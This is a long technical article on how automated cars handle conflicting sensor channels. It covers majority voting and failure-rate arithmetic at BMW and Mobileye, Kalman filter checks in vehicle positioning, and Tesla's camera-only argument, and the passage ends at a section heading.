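The proposed design therefore uses three channels, one each for camera, radar and lidar. Each channel tracks the position and speed of objects and checks whether the car is keeping a safe distance, which increases with the car's speed. If an obstacle in the lane is too close, the channel requests emergency braking, and the car brakes when at least two channels request it. A separate "comfort channel" does the ordinary driving, and an arbiter overrides it only if the comfort channel's response to the danger is too weak. The engineers then have to prove the safety of only the simple emergency mechanism, and can design the comfort channel for a smooth ride.

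The production car's design is slightly more complicated. Its comfort channel plans from a fusion of all the sensors and takes safety constraints into account. The system also computes a separate safety constraint from each sensor channel. If the car's current state violates two or more of these constraints, the system switches from the comfort channel's plan to a safe fallback trajectory, meaning a planned path and speed.

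### Why 1,000 encounters can replace 100,000

Suppose engineers stage 1,000 encounters, and the three channels miss the obstacle 0, 1 and 2 times. Dividing misses by encounters would give the best channel a failure probability of zero, which is far too optimistic after only 1,000 trials. Werling and colleagues use a Bayesian estimate that starts by treating every failure probability between 0 and 1 as equally likely:

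p = (misses + 1) / (encounters + 2).

This gives the channels failure probabilities of 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002. The vote fails when at least two channels miss the same obstacle. If their errors are independent, the probability of that is

p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁵,

or about one encounter in 91,000. The last term corrects for triple misses, which the first three terms count three times.

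Engineers who tested only whether the whole car stopped would need roughly 100,000 encounters without a failure to reach the same estimate. The vote cuts the number of encounters needed by a factor of about a hundred because the channels' small failure probabilities multiply. A thousand encounters are enough to measure a failure that happens once or twice in a thousand, and engineers can then calculate the much lower probability of two such failures at once. They can test all three channels in the same thousand encounters.

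The result is still about 22 times the target of one in two million. By the same formulas, roughly 2,450 encounters without a miss by any channel would be enough to meet the target.

### A cause that blinds all three channels

Now suppose that something blinds all three channels at once in one encounter in 10,000. The probability that the vote fails becomes

10⁻⁴ + (1 − 10⁻⁴) × 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁴.

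The system fails ten times as often as before, and the common cause accounts for about 90% of the failures. Better sensors would hardly help, because even if the common cause were the only reason the channels missed anything, the system would still fail 200 times more often than the target allows.

The test would probably not reveal the problem. There is about a 90% chance (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰) that 1,000 encounters include no case of the common cause, and the engineers would then see the same record of 0, 1 and 2 misses. The dependence also looks small, with a correlation of only about 0.1 between two channels that each miss about one obstacle in 1,000. The hundredfold saving therefore depends on an assumption of independence that the 1,000 encounters cannot confirm.

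Werling and colleagues assume that the channels are independent only for a first analysis, and much of their framework deals with channels that are not. Radar and lidar software can both struggle to tell stationary objects from the background, so both may miss the same stopped car. Rain shortens the distance at which sensors detect obstacles and also makes the road slippery, so late detection tends to coincide with long braking distances. In their example, BMW trains the neural networks of the three channels on separately collected data and checks the training tools for errors. Werling and colleagues accept that using different sensor principles can reduce common influences but often cannot remove them.

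They represent the remaining dependence in a Bayesian network, a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects and which holds a probability distribution for each variable. To build it, engineers list possible influences, such as the car's speed, the angle of the obstacle and the rain. They vary these on a test track and keep the ones that matter. An influence too weak to matter for any one channel stays in the model if it affects several of them. When a common cause is either present or absent, the engineers split the data and estimate the failure rates separately for each condition c:

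P(vote fails) = Σ P(c) × P(vote fails | c).

Channels may be nearly independent within each condition even though they are clearly dependent overall, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model.

In the worked example, 100,000 simulated encounters with the partly blocked lane produced severe or fatal injuries at a rate of 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, about seven times the rate the example assumes for human drivers across all situations. The main reason was speed, because at higher speeds all three channels detected the obstacle later and the car needed more room to stop. Detection was later partly because the car travels further while the channels' software filters out false detections.

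Werling and colleagues decided against shortening the filter delay, which would have caused more false braking, and against lowering the system's top speed, which would have made it much less useful to customers. Instead, they limited how much faster the car may drive than the traffic in the next lane, because congestion there causes vehicles to move into its path. The vote stayed the same, but the car drove more cautiously in the conditions that weakened all its channels.

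### What each voting rule gives up

For n independent channels that each call for braking with probability a, a k-out-of-n rule brakes with probability

Σ C(n, j) aʲ (1 − a)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed from j = k to n,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j channels out of n. On a clear road, a is the false-alarm probability f. In front of a real obstacle it is 1 − m, where m is the probability of a miss. The table gives the results for three common rules, with counts per million cases when m and f are both 0.001. Its last column adds the common cause that blinds every channel once in 10,000 encounters.

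| Rule | Miss | False alarm | Misses per million | False alarms per million | Misses with common cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One out of two | m² | 2f − f² | 1 | 1,999 | 101 |
| Two out of two | 2m − m² | f² | 1,999 | 1 | 2,099 |
| Two out of three | 3m² − 2m³ | 3f² − 2f³ | 3 | 3 | 103 |

A third channel makes both misses and false alarms rare, because no single error can cause either. The common cause removes most of this gain for misses and leaves one-out-of-two and two-out-of-three voting with almost the same miss rate.

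The columns for misses and false alarms measure different things, because a car meets a real obstacle only occasionally but a false alarm can occur at any moment of a drive. Mobileye's chief executive, Amnon Shashua, considered a rule under which the car brakes whenever any one of three sensors signals it to. This rule would make unnecessary braking three times as likely, according to the Driving Vision News article *Mobileye CEO Presentation "Now. Next. Beyond"*.

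Sources disagree about how much false alarms matter. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach to Safe and Scalable Automated Vehicles* (2020) treats them mainly as a comfort problem, because a needless stop causes no crash if the drivers behind keep a safe distance. BMW's framework classifies unnecessary hard braking as a hazard with its own safety requirement. BMW's position seems more realistic, since drivers often follow too closely.

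In two-out-of-three voting, two channels overrule the third even when the third is right. In BMW's model, each channel requests braking at some distance from the obstacle, and the car brakes at the median of the three distances. Suppose the lidar channel detects a stopped vehicle early enough for the car to stop, but the camera and radar channels detect it only at 10 metres. A car travelling at 60 km/h and braking at 7 m/s² needs about 20 metres to stop. Even with no reaction delay, it would hit the vehicle at about 42 km/h.

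Whether a car should act on an alarm from only one channel depends on whether the channels' errors are independent. Suppose an obstacle is present in one case in 1,000, each channel has the error rates used in the table, and only the camera channel reports the obstacle. If errors are independent, a false alarm from the camera is far more likely than a miss by both radar and lidar, so the probability of an obstacle falls to about one in a million. But suppose the obstacles are stationary, and radar and lidar both miss the same 1% of them. The camera's alarm then raises the probability of an obstacle from 0.1% to about 1%. Braking is now worthwhile if a collision would do more than 100 times as much harm as braking, yet a plain vote ignores the alarm. BMW's production car may do better, because its comfort channel uses the fused data and could react to the obstacle before a second constraint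 is violated.

### Mobileye's bound

Mobileye had made a similar case for voting eight years earlier. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) aimed for a fatal accident rate a thousand times lower than that of human drivers, which was about one per million hours. Proving through test driving that a system had reached this rate would take about a billion hours, or 30 billion miles, and the testing would have to start again after a change to the planning software.

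They proposed building three subsystems on different technologies and letting the majority decide whether a situation is dangerous. They did not require full independence. Their condition for any two subsystems is

P(both fail) ≤ c × P(one fails) × P(the other fails),

where c = 1 covers independent errors and c = 10 allows joint failures ten times as often as independence would predict. If each subsystem misses a danger with probability at most p, any given pair misses it together with probability at most cp². A majority can only miss a danger that at least one pair misses, and there are three pairs, so the probability of a miss is at most 3cp². The same reasoning applies to "ghosts", Mobileye's word for dangers that are not there. The probability of either kind of error is therefore at most 6cp².

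With c = 1 and a target of 10⁻⁹ per hour, each subsystem can be allowed an error of either kind about once in 77,000 hours. This is why Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say that on the order of 10⁵ hours of data can replace 10⁹. Moderate dependence weakens the argument only slightly, because the data needed grows with the square root of c, so even c = 100 would multiply it by only ten.

The value of c is hard to know. Whatever it is, the bound meets the target only if cp² is below about 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, so any two subsystems may miss the same danger at most once in six billion hours. A common cause that blinded two of them once in a million hours would exceed the whole target a thousandfold, and 100,000 hours of data would most likely include no instance of it.

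The argument that c is small therefore has to rest on knowledge of the sensors. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that radar works well in bad weather but can fail because of irrelevant metal objects, while cameras have the opposite strengths and weaknesses. They concede that fog, heavy rain and snow affect both cameras and lidar, but they expect the camera to miss objects and the lidar to report objects that aren't there, so the two would rarely make the same kind of mistake. They add that the car would drive slowly if fog affected its lidar, so an unnecessary stop would do little harm.

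This is plausible for the examples they chose. BMW's example of stationary objects fits less easily, because the radar and lidar errors there are both misses.

### Two complete subsystems

Mobileye later organised its sensors into two subsystems, one using only cameras and the other only radar and lidar. According to Mobileye's *True Redundancy*, each subsystem builds a full model of the car's surroundings, and the company has built one development car that drives on cameras alone and another that drives on radar and lidar alone. Mobileye contrasts this design with the common practice of fusing data from sensors that each detect only part of the scene.

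If two subsystems each make a serious error less than once in 30,000 hours, and the errors are independent, both should fail together only about once in 30,000 × 30,000 hours, or roughly a billion hours, according to MacSurfer's *Intel's Mobileye wants to dominate driverless cars*, the text of a 2018 Ars Technica article.

Mobileye likewise describes the probability of missing a critical object as the product of the two subsystems' probabilities of missing it. That holds only under a one-out-of-two rule, which produces more false alarms.

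Another advantage, according to Shashua, is that if one subsystem fails, the car can continue safely on the other, whereas a car that fuses its sensors early would have to stop at once. This works when the car can tell which subsystem has failed, for example because a sensor has stopped sending data. It does not resolve cases where both subsystems seem to be working but contradict each other.

Mobileye also has a theoretical reason for training the channels separately. Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz illustrate it in *Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility* with an artificial learning problem. Three signals each give the wrong answer with a small probability ε, and their errors are independent. Two of the signals, which correspond to radar and lidar, are easy to learn, and the third, which corresponds to the camera, is hard. Training a separate system for each signal and taking a majority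 vote gives an error of order ε². A single network trained on all three at once stays at an error of ε for about T/ε, where T is the time needed to learn the hard signal alone.

This is probably because the network soon learns the easy signals and needs the hard one only when they disagree, which happens in about 2ε of the examples. It therefore gets very little practice at using the hard signal to resolve disagreements. The result proves that early fusion can fail to use a channel, but real sensor data are much messier, and the problem may be milder there.

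### Why a path cannot be put to a majority

Three channels always produce a majority when they answer yes or no, but usually not when each outputs a path. Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz give the example of three systems that each predict where the car's lane is. Their predictions will practically never be identical, so no prediction gets a majority. A designer could treat predictions within some tolerance as equal, but then system A might agree with B, and B with C, while A and C differ by more than the tolerance.

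Taking the middle value works for a single number, such as BMW's braking distance, but it can fail when applied separately to numbers that depend on each other, such as steering angle and speed. Suppose three planners respond to an obstacle ahead. One swerves left at constant speed, one swerves right at constant speed, and one stays in the lane and brakes. All three plans avoid the obstacle. But the middle steering angle is straight ahead, and the middle speed is the constant one because two of the three plans keep it, so combining them drives the car into the obstacle.

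Mobileye presented its solution, Primary-Guardian-Fallback, in 2024. The Primary proposes an answer, such as the position of the lane. The Guardian only makes a yes-or-no check of whether that answer is valid. If the Guardian accepts the answer, the car uses it. Otherwise, the car uses the Fallback's own prediction.

Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz state that if each part fails with probability at most ε and the failures are independent, the whole system's error is of order ε², as with a majority vote. The reason is easy to work out. Let p, g and f now be the failure probabilities of the Primary, the Guardian and the Fallback. The car uses a wrong answer if the Guardian accepts a wrong proposal (pg), if it correctly rejects a wrong proposal but the Fallback is wrong too (p(1−g)f), or if it rejects a good proposal and the Fallback is wrong ((1−p)gf). The sum is

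pg + pf + gf − 2pgf,

which is exactly the formula for BMW's vote. The system fails only when at least two of its three parts fail. The weakness is the same as well: if the Guardian shares a blind spot with the Primary, it will approve the Primary's mistakes.

Engineers often call such arrangements doer-checker designs. TrustMotion's *E/E Architectures on the Way to Level 4* describes one by the computer scientist Hermann Kopetz, with a primary system, a monitor, a fallback and a separate decision system that chooses between them. Werling and colleagues note that the design of BMW's production car strongly resembles both Mobileye's design and a similar one called Doer/Checker/Fallback. In BMW's version, the comfort channel is the doer, and the checker is a vote among three sensor channels.

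*The Safety Shell* (2023) describes a variant for cars with several complete driving channels. The system gives each channel a safety score and chooses among them by score and preference rather than by vote. If no channel scores high enough to count as safe, the car may stay with its current one as long as that channel's score remains above a lower threshold, which marks immediate danger. At or below that threshold, the car switches to an escape trajectory. The gap between the two thresholds keeps the car from making an emergency manoeuvre over every small loss of confidence.

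A fallback also makes a car more cautious. *SafetyNet* (2021) tested a machine-learned planner in simulation with and without a fallback layer that could replace its trajectories. The layer cut collisions by 95% and close calls by 40%, but increased overly cautious ("passive") driving by 29.5%. The trade-off is worthwhile if the simulation is realistic, though a car that hesitates in real traffic may create risks that a simulator does not reproduce.

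### Doubts about independence

Critics questioned Mobileye's arithmetic soon after the 2017 paper. Philip Koopman, a safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, praised the company for laying out its assumptions but doubted that lidar and radar failures would be as independent as it supposed. "Someone will have to demonstrate they are true in practice," he said of the assumptions in an EE Times interview quoted in the Ars Technica article. Sam Abuelsamid, an analyst at Navigant Research, pointed out that the software that combines the subsystems can add failures of its own. A simple voter limits that risk, and in BMW's example engineers must test every line and branch of the voter's code.

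Part of Mobileye's answer was already in the 2017 paper, which assumes only approximate independence. The company also points to its two development cars as evidence of redundancy. The cars show that each subsystem can drive on its own, which many backup sensors cannot, but not that the subsystems fail at different times, since both could miss the same unusual obstacle. Within each subsystem, Mobileye also uses different algorithms for the same task. The camera subsystem, for example, detects vehicles both by recognising patterns in a single image and by triangulating between several cameras. This guards against a flaw in one algorithm but not against glare that affects all the lenses.

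By 2024 Mobileye no longer presented a low failure rate as sufficient. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2024), in *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving*, added a requirement that the system eliminate unreasonable risks, with the company stating openly which risks it considers unreasonable. This makes the safety case less dependent on multiplying the subsystems' failure rates, but any claim about how rarely two subsystems fail together still needs evidence about c.

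Designers can also try to make the channels more different. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) pairs an AI perception path with a simpler one that uses fixed rules instead of AI, so that the second path can keep working in scenes missing from the AI's training data. BMW's example uses neural networks in all three channels but trains each on separate data. That helps against errors peculiar to one dataset, but three datasets collected in ordinary traffic may all lack the same rare scene.

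Werling and colleagues acknowledge that failures are so rare that engineers can hardly use them to estimate how strongly the channels depend on each other. They therefore keep checking after the cars are on sale. In their example, a team works around the clock to analyse every controlled stop the system makes in customers' cars, and switches the system off on any stretch of road where unexpected incidents cluster. BMW reports that the Personal Pilot L3 performs within expected norms but gives no figures for how often its channels disagree or fail together.

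## How a vehicle settles conflicting estimates of its position

As with planned paths, a majority vote rarely works for estimates of a car's position, so most developers fuse the channels' estimates into one and discard any reading too far from it.

In *Drift with Devil*, Shen, Won and colleagues (2020) calculate from common car, lane and shoulder widths that a sideways position error of about 0.9 metres is enough to take a car off a local road. Obstacle detection may not prevent this, because in highly automated cars only the positioning software checks whether the car has left the road.

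### What each channel contributes

*Localization component design*, part of the documentation for the open-source self-driving system Autoware, lists what each kind of sensor offers and what makes it unreliable. Four kinds matter most for a car.

| Channel | What it provides | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite positioning | Position on the globe, to about 10 m, or about 10 cm with corrections | Buildings and tunnels block the signals |
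| Lidar map-matching | Position on a stored map, to about 10 cm | The surroundings have changed since the mapping, or have few distinctive features |
| Inertial sensors | Acceleration and rotation | Small errors add up over time |
| Wheel speeds | Speed and distance travelled | Wheels slip or bounce on bad surfaces |

Satellite positioning includes GPS and similar systems such as China's BeiDou. The corrections come from a reference station at a known location, which receives the same signals and so can measure most of their errors. In lidar map-matching, software looks for the position where the current laser scan best fits the map. Uber's test car in Tempe also used this method.

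Inertial sensors need no outside signal, so neither weather nor jamming affects them, but they measure only changes in motion. If the measured sideways acceleration is wrong by a constant 0.05 m/s², the calculated position is off by ½ × 0.05 × 6² = 0.9 metres after six seconds. The other channels therefore have to keep correcting the position estimate.

Satellite positioning works best in open country and lidar matching works best among buildings, so they tend to fail in different places. A tunnel can cause both to fail at once, because it blocks the satellite signals and its plain walls give the lidar little to match.

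### One cycle of a Kalman filter

Vehicles usually combine, or fuse, position estimates with a Kalman filter. Shen and colleagues found it in 14 of 18 papers on fused vehicle positioning at leading robotics conferences in 2018 and 2019. The filter stores an estimate x and a variance P, the square of the estimated standard deviation of the error in x. Engineers call a filter with a small P "confident". Real filters track position, velocity and orientation together, but the car's sideways position is enough to show the steps.

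The filter first predicts. It shifts the old estimate by the movement d that the inertial sensors imply, and adds a variance Q because that movement is uncertain:

x⁻ = x + d, and P⁻ = P + Q.

A measurement z then arrives, say from the satellite receiver, with its own variance R. The filter compares it with the prediction. The difference is the innovation,

y = z − x⁻,

and if the two err independently, its expected variance is S = P⁻ + R. The filter next computes a weight for the measurement, the Kalman gain:

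K = P⁻ / S.

The gain is close to 1 when the prediction is much less certain than the measurement, and close to 0 in the opposite case. Last comes the update:

new x = x⁻ + Ky, and new P = (1 − K)P⁻.

The formula for the new P does not include the innovation y. The filter's estimated uncertainty therefore shrinks after every measurement it uses, by the same amount whether the measurement matched the prediction or was a metre away from it.

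Designers therefore add a separate test for disagreement. The filter divides y² by S and rejects the measurement if the result exceeds a threshold, usually 3.84. If the variances are right and the errors are normally distributed, a threshold of 3.84 rejects only 5% of good measurements.

Suppose the satellite receiver puts the car 1.2 metres to the side of the predicted position, with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres. The table shows how two filters treat this reading.

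| | Confident filter | Loose filter |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the prediction | 0.1 m | 0.5 m |
| Expected variance of the innovation, S | 0.01 + 0.25 = 0.26 | 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 |
| Score, 1.2² / S | 5.5 | 2.9 |
| Decision | Reject | Accept |
| Change in the estimate | None | 0.6 m |

The disagreement is the same size in both cases, and only the filter's confidence in its prediction differs. The test is based on the assumption that the prediction is right, so it can't show whether the prediction or the measurement is wrong.

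A single rejection has little effect on the position estimate and is not good evidence of a fault. The confident filter has a gain of about 0.04, so accepting the reading would have moved its estimate by less than 5 centimetres. A healthy receiver that reports five times a second would fail the test about once every four seconds. Three failures in a row would happen by chance only once in 8,000 tries if successive errors were independent, but an error from a signal bouncing off a building can last for several readings.

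Real errors may also not follow the normal distribution, as *Fault Detection Algorithm for Gaussian Mixture Noises* points out for lidar and inertial positioning. If large errors are more common than the test assumes, it rejects more than 5% of healthy readings.

### Baidu's Apollo system

The Chinese technology company Baidu published an unusually full account of the positioning system in Apollo, its self-driving project, in *Robust and Precise Vehicle Localization based on Multi-sensor Fusion* (Wan, Yang and colleagues, 2017). A Kalman filter predicts the vehicle's position from inertial data 200 times a second. Lidar matching corrects the prediction 10 times a second, and satellite positioning corrects it 5 times a second. The system does not use wheel speeds.

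The system calculates a new variance for each correction. The lidar software scores how well the scan fits the map at many positions around the predicted one. The variance is small if one position fits far better than the rest, and large if many fit about equally well. For the satellite channel, the variance depends on how closely the individual signals fit the computed position. A channel therefore loses weight when its variance rises, without any explicit decision that it has failed. In one example, the lidar gave a poor position because the map was outdated, and the satellite channel kept the fused estimate accurate. In another, the lidar kept the estimate accurate when something blocked the satellite signals.

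Wan and colleagues tested the system on about 60 kilometres of driving. On ordinary roads, its typical (root-mean-square) horizontal error was 5.4 centimetres and its largest was 55 centimetres, compared with 7.5 and 56 centimetres without satellites. Where tall buildings or trees weakened the satellite signals, adding the satellite channel raised the typical error from 7.0 to 7.3 centimetres but reduced the largest from 32 to 26 centimetres. They reported no error figures for the 2 kilometres of tunnels because they had no accurate reference path to compare with.

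The lidar channel also combined evidence about how strongly surfaces reflect the laser and how high they are. Workers had repaved one test district after Baidu mapped it, which changed the reflections. A version that relied on reflections alone was at one point 11.9 metres off. Adding height with a fixed weight, along with a better estimate of the car's heading, still left a worst error of 8 metres. The worst error fell to 32 centimetres once the software gave more weight to whichever evidence produced the sharper match.

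These are strong results for 2017, but 60 kilometres is far too little to reveal rare failures. The method also depends on a failing channel having a large estimated variance, but a scan that fits the wrong part of the map very well has a small one.

The channels are not fully independent, because the lidar software searches around the filter's predicted position and the satellite software uses the same prediction to help resolve its measurements. A good prediction makes both more accurate, but an error in it can spread to the channels that should correct it, and they may then agree on a wrong position.

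### When the filter rejects the right channel

Suppose the confident filter in the example is wrong, and the car is 1.2 metres to the side. The filter rejects the correct satellite reading and goes on predicting. If nothing else corrects it, Q is added to its variance at every step, and the same reading passes the test once the filter's standard deviation reaches about 0.35 metres. But if the lidar keeps matching an outdated map, each match reduces the variance again, and the filter may never accept the satellite readings. A filter can also stay wrong if its designer set Q too low, or if the disagreement grows faster than the variance.

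A lunar lander built by the Japanese company ispace crashed in April 2023 after its software rejected correct altitude readings. To protect against a faulty sensor, the software was designed to reject readings that were too far from its own estimate. According to ispace's *Landing Anomaly Identified for Future Mission Improvements* (2023), the measured altitude rose sharply when the lander crossed the rim of a crater, a cliff about 3 kilometres high. The software treated this as a sensor fault and ignored the sensor's altitude data from then on. The lander slowed to less than 1 metre per second, as if about to touch down, while it was still about 5 kilometres up. It descended slowly until it ran out of fuel and then fell.

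The company had changed the landing site after the main design review, and its simulations did not adequately represent the terrain on the new route. Better simulations might have exposed the problem. The software could also have treated a long run of rejected readings as evidence against its own estimate, since a sensor that keeps giving plausible, steadily changing readings is probably not broken.

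### When the filter follows the wrong channel

A loose filter has the opposite problem. Suppose its estimate is correct and the satellite reading, 1.2 metres to the side, is wrong. The filter accepts the reading and moves 0.6 metres. If the next reading repeats the error before the lidar reports, the filter moves another 0.2 metres. It is now 0.8 metres off, and its standard deviation has fallen from 0.5 to 0.29 metres (ignoring Q). An accurate lidar reading, with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres, would then score

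0.8² / (0.083 + 0.01) ≈ 6.9,

and the filter would reject it. Two consistent wrong readings have turned a loose filter into an overconfident one.

Shen and colleagues found this effect in Baidu's released version of Apollo's filter, which uses the rejection test. They replayed four minutes of recorded driving with false satellite positions, like those an attacker might broadcast, and searched for the most damaging ones. In 76% of the ten-second windows they tried, even these moved the estimate less than 0.9 metres sideways. The test limited how far the first false reading could move the estimate, and the lidar corrected the error before the next one arrived. In 14% of the windows, however, the error grew exponentially and passed 2 metres. The lidar's correct readings then failed the test and could no longer correct the error.

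The failures tended to occur when the filter and the lidar software both reported unusually high uncertainty. In simulated driving without sensor noise, the error never exceeded 8 centimetres. Fusion therefore protected the car well most of the time, but it was least protective when the car's position information was already least reliable.

The 2016 crash of the European Mars lander Schiaparelli shows that detecting a disagreement is of little use without a good response. ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed* traces the failure to an inertial sensor that briefly exceeded its range while the craft was rotating fast under its parachute. This gave the software a badly wrong estimate of the lander's orientation, which it used to convert the radar's distance to the ground into a height. As a result, it calculated that the craft was below the surface.

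On the Schiaparelli lander, a check between the radar height and the inertial height failed, according to Spaceflight101's *Weak Simulations, Inadequate Software & Mismanagement caused Schiaparelli Crash Landing*. The software used the radar result anyway, because its designers considered a landing without radar impossible. The lander shed its back shell about 3.7 kilometres above the ground. A rule rejecting negative altitudes would have caught this error, but the software would still have needed another way to estimate the lander's height.

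### How satellite receivers check themselves

Changing the rejection threshold reduces one of these dangers but increases the other. Satellite receivers have a check that does not depend on the filter's confidence, because it compares the satellites' signals with each other. Aircraft have used this check, called receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM), for decades.

A satellite navigation receiver has to solve for four unknowns: its three coordinates and the error of its own clock. Each satellite gives one measured distance, so four satellites produce a position that fits all four distances perfectly, even if one is wrong. With a fifth satellite, a large error in one distance will generally leave no position that fits all five, which reveals the fault. The receiver can't identify the faulty satellite, because leaving out any one of the five leaves four that fit perfectly. With six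 satellites, the receiver can leave out each one in turn and check whether the other five fit a single position. Only the group without the faulty satellite is consistent, so the receiver can exclude that satellite and continue calculating its position.

These are minimum numbers. The National Academies' *The Global Positioning System* (1995) notes that even six satellites may not be enough if they are badly placed relative to the user. In either case, an altimeter that measures air pressure can replace one satellite, according to a US Federal Aviation Administration presentation (FAA 2009).

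*When to Trust the BIM* (2026), a paper on robots that find their position using digital building plans, uses separate measures for the smallest error a system can detect and the smallest error it can trace to a cause.

Aviation also sets a stricter limit on false alarms, about 1 in 15,000 compared with 1 in 20 for the usual filter test. In one dimension, this limit would raise the threshold from 3.84 to about 16. The confident filter in the example would then accept disagreements of up to 2 metres, which is far too much for a car in a lane. Some aircraft approaches, by contrast, allow a horizontal error of about 560 metres.

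Because any threshold lets some errors through, integrity monitoring also calculates a protection level, a bound on how large an undetected error could be. If the bound exceeds the error the manoeuvre allows, the pilot must not rely on the satellites, even if no check has failed. A car could use the same rule to slow down before any two channels visibly disagree.

*Jackknife ARAIM* (2025) describes how advanced versions combine several satellite systems and handle simultaneous faults, which takes more computation. *AMISS* (Shankar, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to aircraft that navigate by matching the Earth's magnetic field to a map. Its method compares groups of measurements within a time window to detect errors in the map and to bound those too small to detect. So far it has been shown on synthetic flight data with inserted faults. Lidar matching also depends on a map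 that may be wrong, so a similar bound would be useful for cars.

RAIM can miss an error when one cause shifts all the satellite distances consistently, because they still fit a single position. A transmitter imitating every satellite could do this. A receiver can detect the error only by comparing the result with other data, such as movement measured by the wheels and inertial sensors. *Two stage GNSS outlier detection for factor graph optimization based GNSS-RTK/INS/odometer fusion* (2025) uses these sensors as a reference for finding bad satellite readings.

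*FAST-LIVGO* (2026) combines the two comparisons. It first checks the satellites against each other, then checks those that pass against a prediction from lidar, cameras and inertial sensors. If the surroundings have too few features for a reliable prediction, it skips the second test and accepts every satellite that passed the first. This prevents a drifting prediction from excluding good satellites, but it also removes the only protection against wrong satellites that agree with each other. The choice is sensible if blocked views and drift are much more common than deliberate interference.

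### What developers disclose today

Robotaxi companies usually describe in general terms how their cars determine their position. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in the United States, says its cars match live sensor data to its own detailed maps and do not rely solely on GPS, because the signal can weaken.

According to Autoware's documentation, its standard configuration uses lidar matching to supply the position and satellites only to find the starting point. The two channels therefore can't conflict while the car is driving, but the car also can't use satellite data to detect an error in the lidar match.

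An optional Autoware module, off by default, restores the use of satellite positions. If the receiver reports a standard deviation of at most 0.1 metres, the module passes on only the satellite position. Above an upper limit (0.2 metres in the flowchart, 0.25 in the list of settings), it passes on only the lidar position. In between, it passes on both. It also switches to lidar alone if the receiver's height or heading is too uncertain, or if no satellite data arrive for a second.

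This arbitration rule relies on the receiver's estimate of its own error and does not compare the two positions. Its designers chose it because that estimate is usable, while the lidar matcher reports only a preset error. As a result, if the receiver's position is wrong but its reported error is small, the vehicle uses that position and disregards the lidar matcher's.

Autoware's filter does compare each reading with its own prediction. ROS Index's *autoware_ekf_localizer*, which documents a version from September 2026, states that the filter skips any measurement whose Mahalanobis distance from the prediction exceeds a threshold. In one dimension, this distance is the innovation divided by its expected standard deviation, which is the square root of the score used above. An older version, documented in TIER IV's *ekf localizer*, had a default threshold of 10,000. This in effect switched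 the test off, because the confident filter in the example would reject a position only if it were more than 5 kilometres from its prediction.

### When a car loses its position

A car should treat its position as lost when the likely error is too large for its lane, even if the software still outputs a precise-looking estimate. One sign is a large variance. Another is a long run of rejected readings, which can appear while the variance is still small. Autoware requires its positioning software to warn an error monitor when the estimate is unreliable. It also calls for a status signal showing whether the car can continue using its on-board functions or the map.

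The car can usually continue for a short distance. If it loses all outside references on a straight road and its heading estimate is off by half a degree, it drifts sideways by about 0.9 metres for every 100 metres it travels, which takes about seven seconds at 50 km/h. Braking gently from that speed, at 2 m/s², would stop it in 48 metres. Slowing down early has little downside and gives the satellite signal or the lidar more time to recover before the car leaves its lane. It helps less if the car has only inertial sensors, because their errors grow with time even at low speed.

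Local sensing can extend this distance considerably. A camera or lidar that detects lane markings can keep the car in its lane without knowing how far along the road it is. Autoware's documentation warns that this method is unreliable when markings are worn or covered by rain or snow, and at intersections, where a car also needs to know where each lane leads.

If the markings disappear too, stopping is usually safest, provided the car stops while its last good position is still accurate enough to find the side of the road. In a tunnel, where stopping is dangerous, it may be better to follow the lane slowly to the exit and let the satellite receiver recover there. By then, the filter's variance should be large enough for it to accept the first good reading.

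## Tesla's case against extra sensors and Waymo's answer

BMW, Mobileye and Baidu use several kinds of sensor and try to manage the conflicts between them. Tesla avoids such conflicts by driving on cameras alone. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, defended this choice in an August 2025 post, writing that lidar and radar make a car less safe because of "sensor contention". "If lidars/radars disagree with cameras, which one wins?" he asked. Electrek, a news site that often criticises Tesla, reprinted the post in *Elon Musk is lying about Tesla’s self-driving* (2025).

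### When a second sensor makes things worse

Musk's argument is strongest when the second channel is much weaker than the first and the software has no good way to choose between them. Suppose the camera channel gives the wrong answer to a yes-or-no question in 1% of cases and the radar channel in 5%, independently. They disagree in 5.9% of cases. If the system then picks a channel at random, it is wrong in 3% of all cases, three times as often as the camera alone. To beat the camera, it has to pick the right channel in more than 84% of disagreements. If it picks correctly in 95% of them, its overall error rate falls to about 0.35%.

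Braking at every disagreement would not help much either, because radar errors would cause most of them. Uber suppressed its car's braking out of a similar fear of false alarms.

A better second sensor makes it easier to choose which channel to trust when the two disagree. If the radar channel also errs in only 1% of cases, the software just has to choose correctly more than half the time. Musk has accepted a version of this point. In May 2021 he told Electrek in private messages that radar had begun to add more noise than information, but also that "vision with high-resolution radar would be better than pure vision", though he said no such radar existed. Electrek replied with examples of high-definition radars, and reports that Waymo's cars now carry six. Musk's 2021 objection was therefore to the radar Tesla had, and it does not rule out a second sensor in principle.

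His question also has an answer when there are three channels, since two can outvote the third.

### How Tesla came to rely on cameras

Most developers of self-driving cars long agreed that a car needs several kinds of sensor. In *Seeing Like a Sedan*, Miller traces this view to a desert race that the US military's research agency held in 2005. The winning car, Stanford University's Stanley, combined laser scanners, a camera and radar, so radar could still detect metal obstacles when dust obscured the other sensors.

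Tesla rejected that view at a public event in April 2019. Musk called lidar "a fool's errand", and Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's senior director of AI, argued that people drive with their eyes and that signs, signals and road markings are all designed for vision. Cost was also a factor. According to Miller, a Waymo car in 2019 may have carried more than $100,000 of sensors and computers, while Tesla's approach added perhaps $2,000 to the cost of a car. Cheaper hardware let Tesla collect data from far more cars, and by then it had data from over a billion miles of driving, compared with Waymo's 10 million.

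Tesla's cars still had a forward radar at that point. The company began leaving it out of the Model 3 and Model Y in May 2021 and out of its larger models in 2022. Its engineers reportedly tried to persuade Musk to keep it.

### Complaints about unexpected braking

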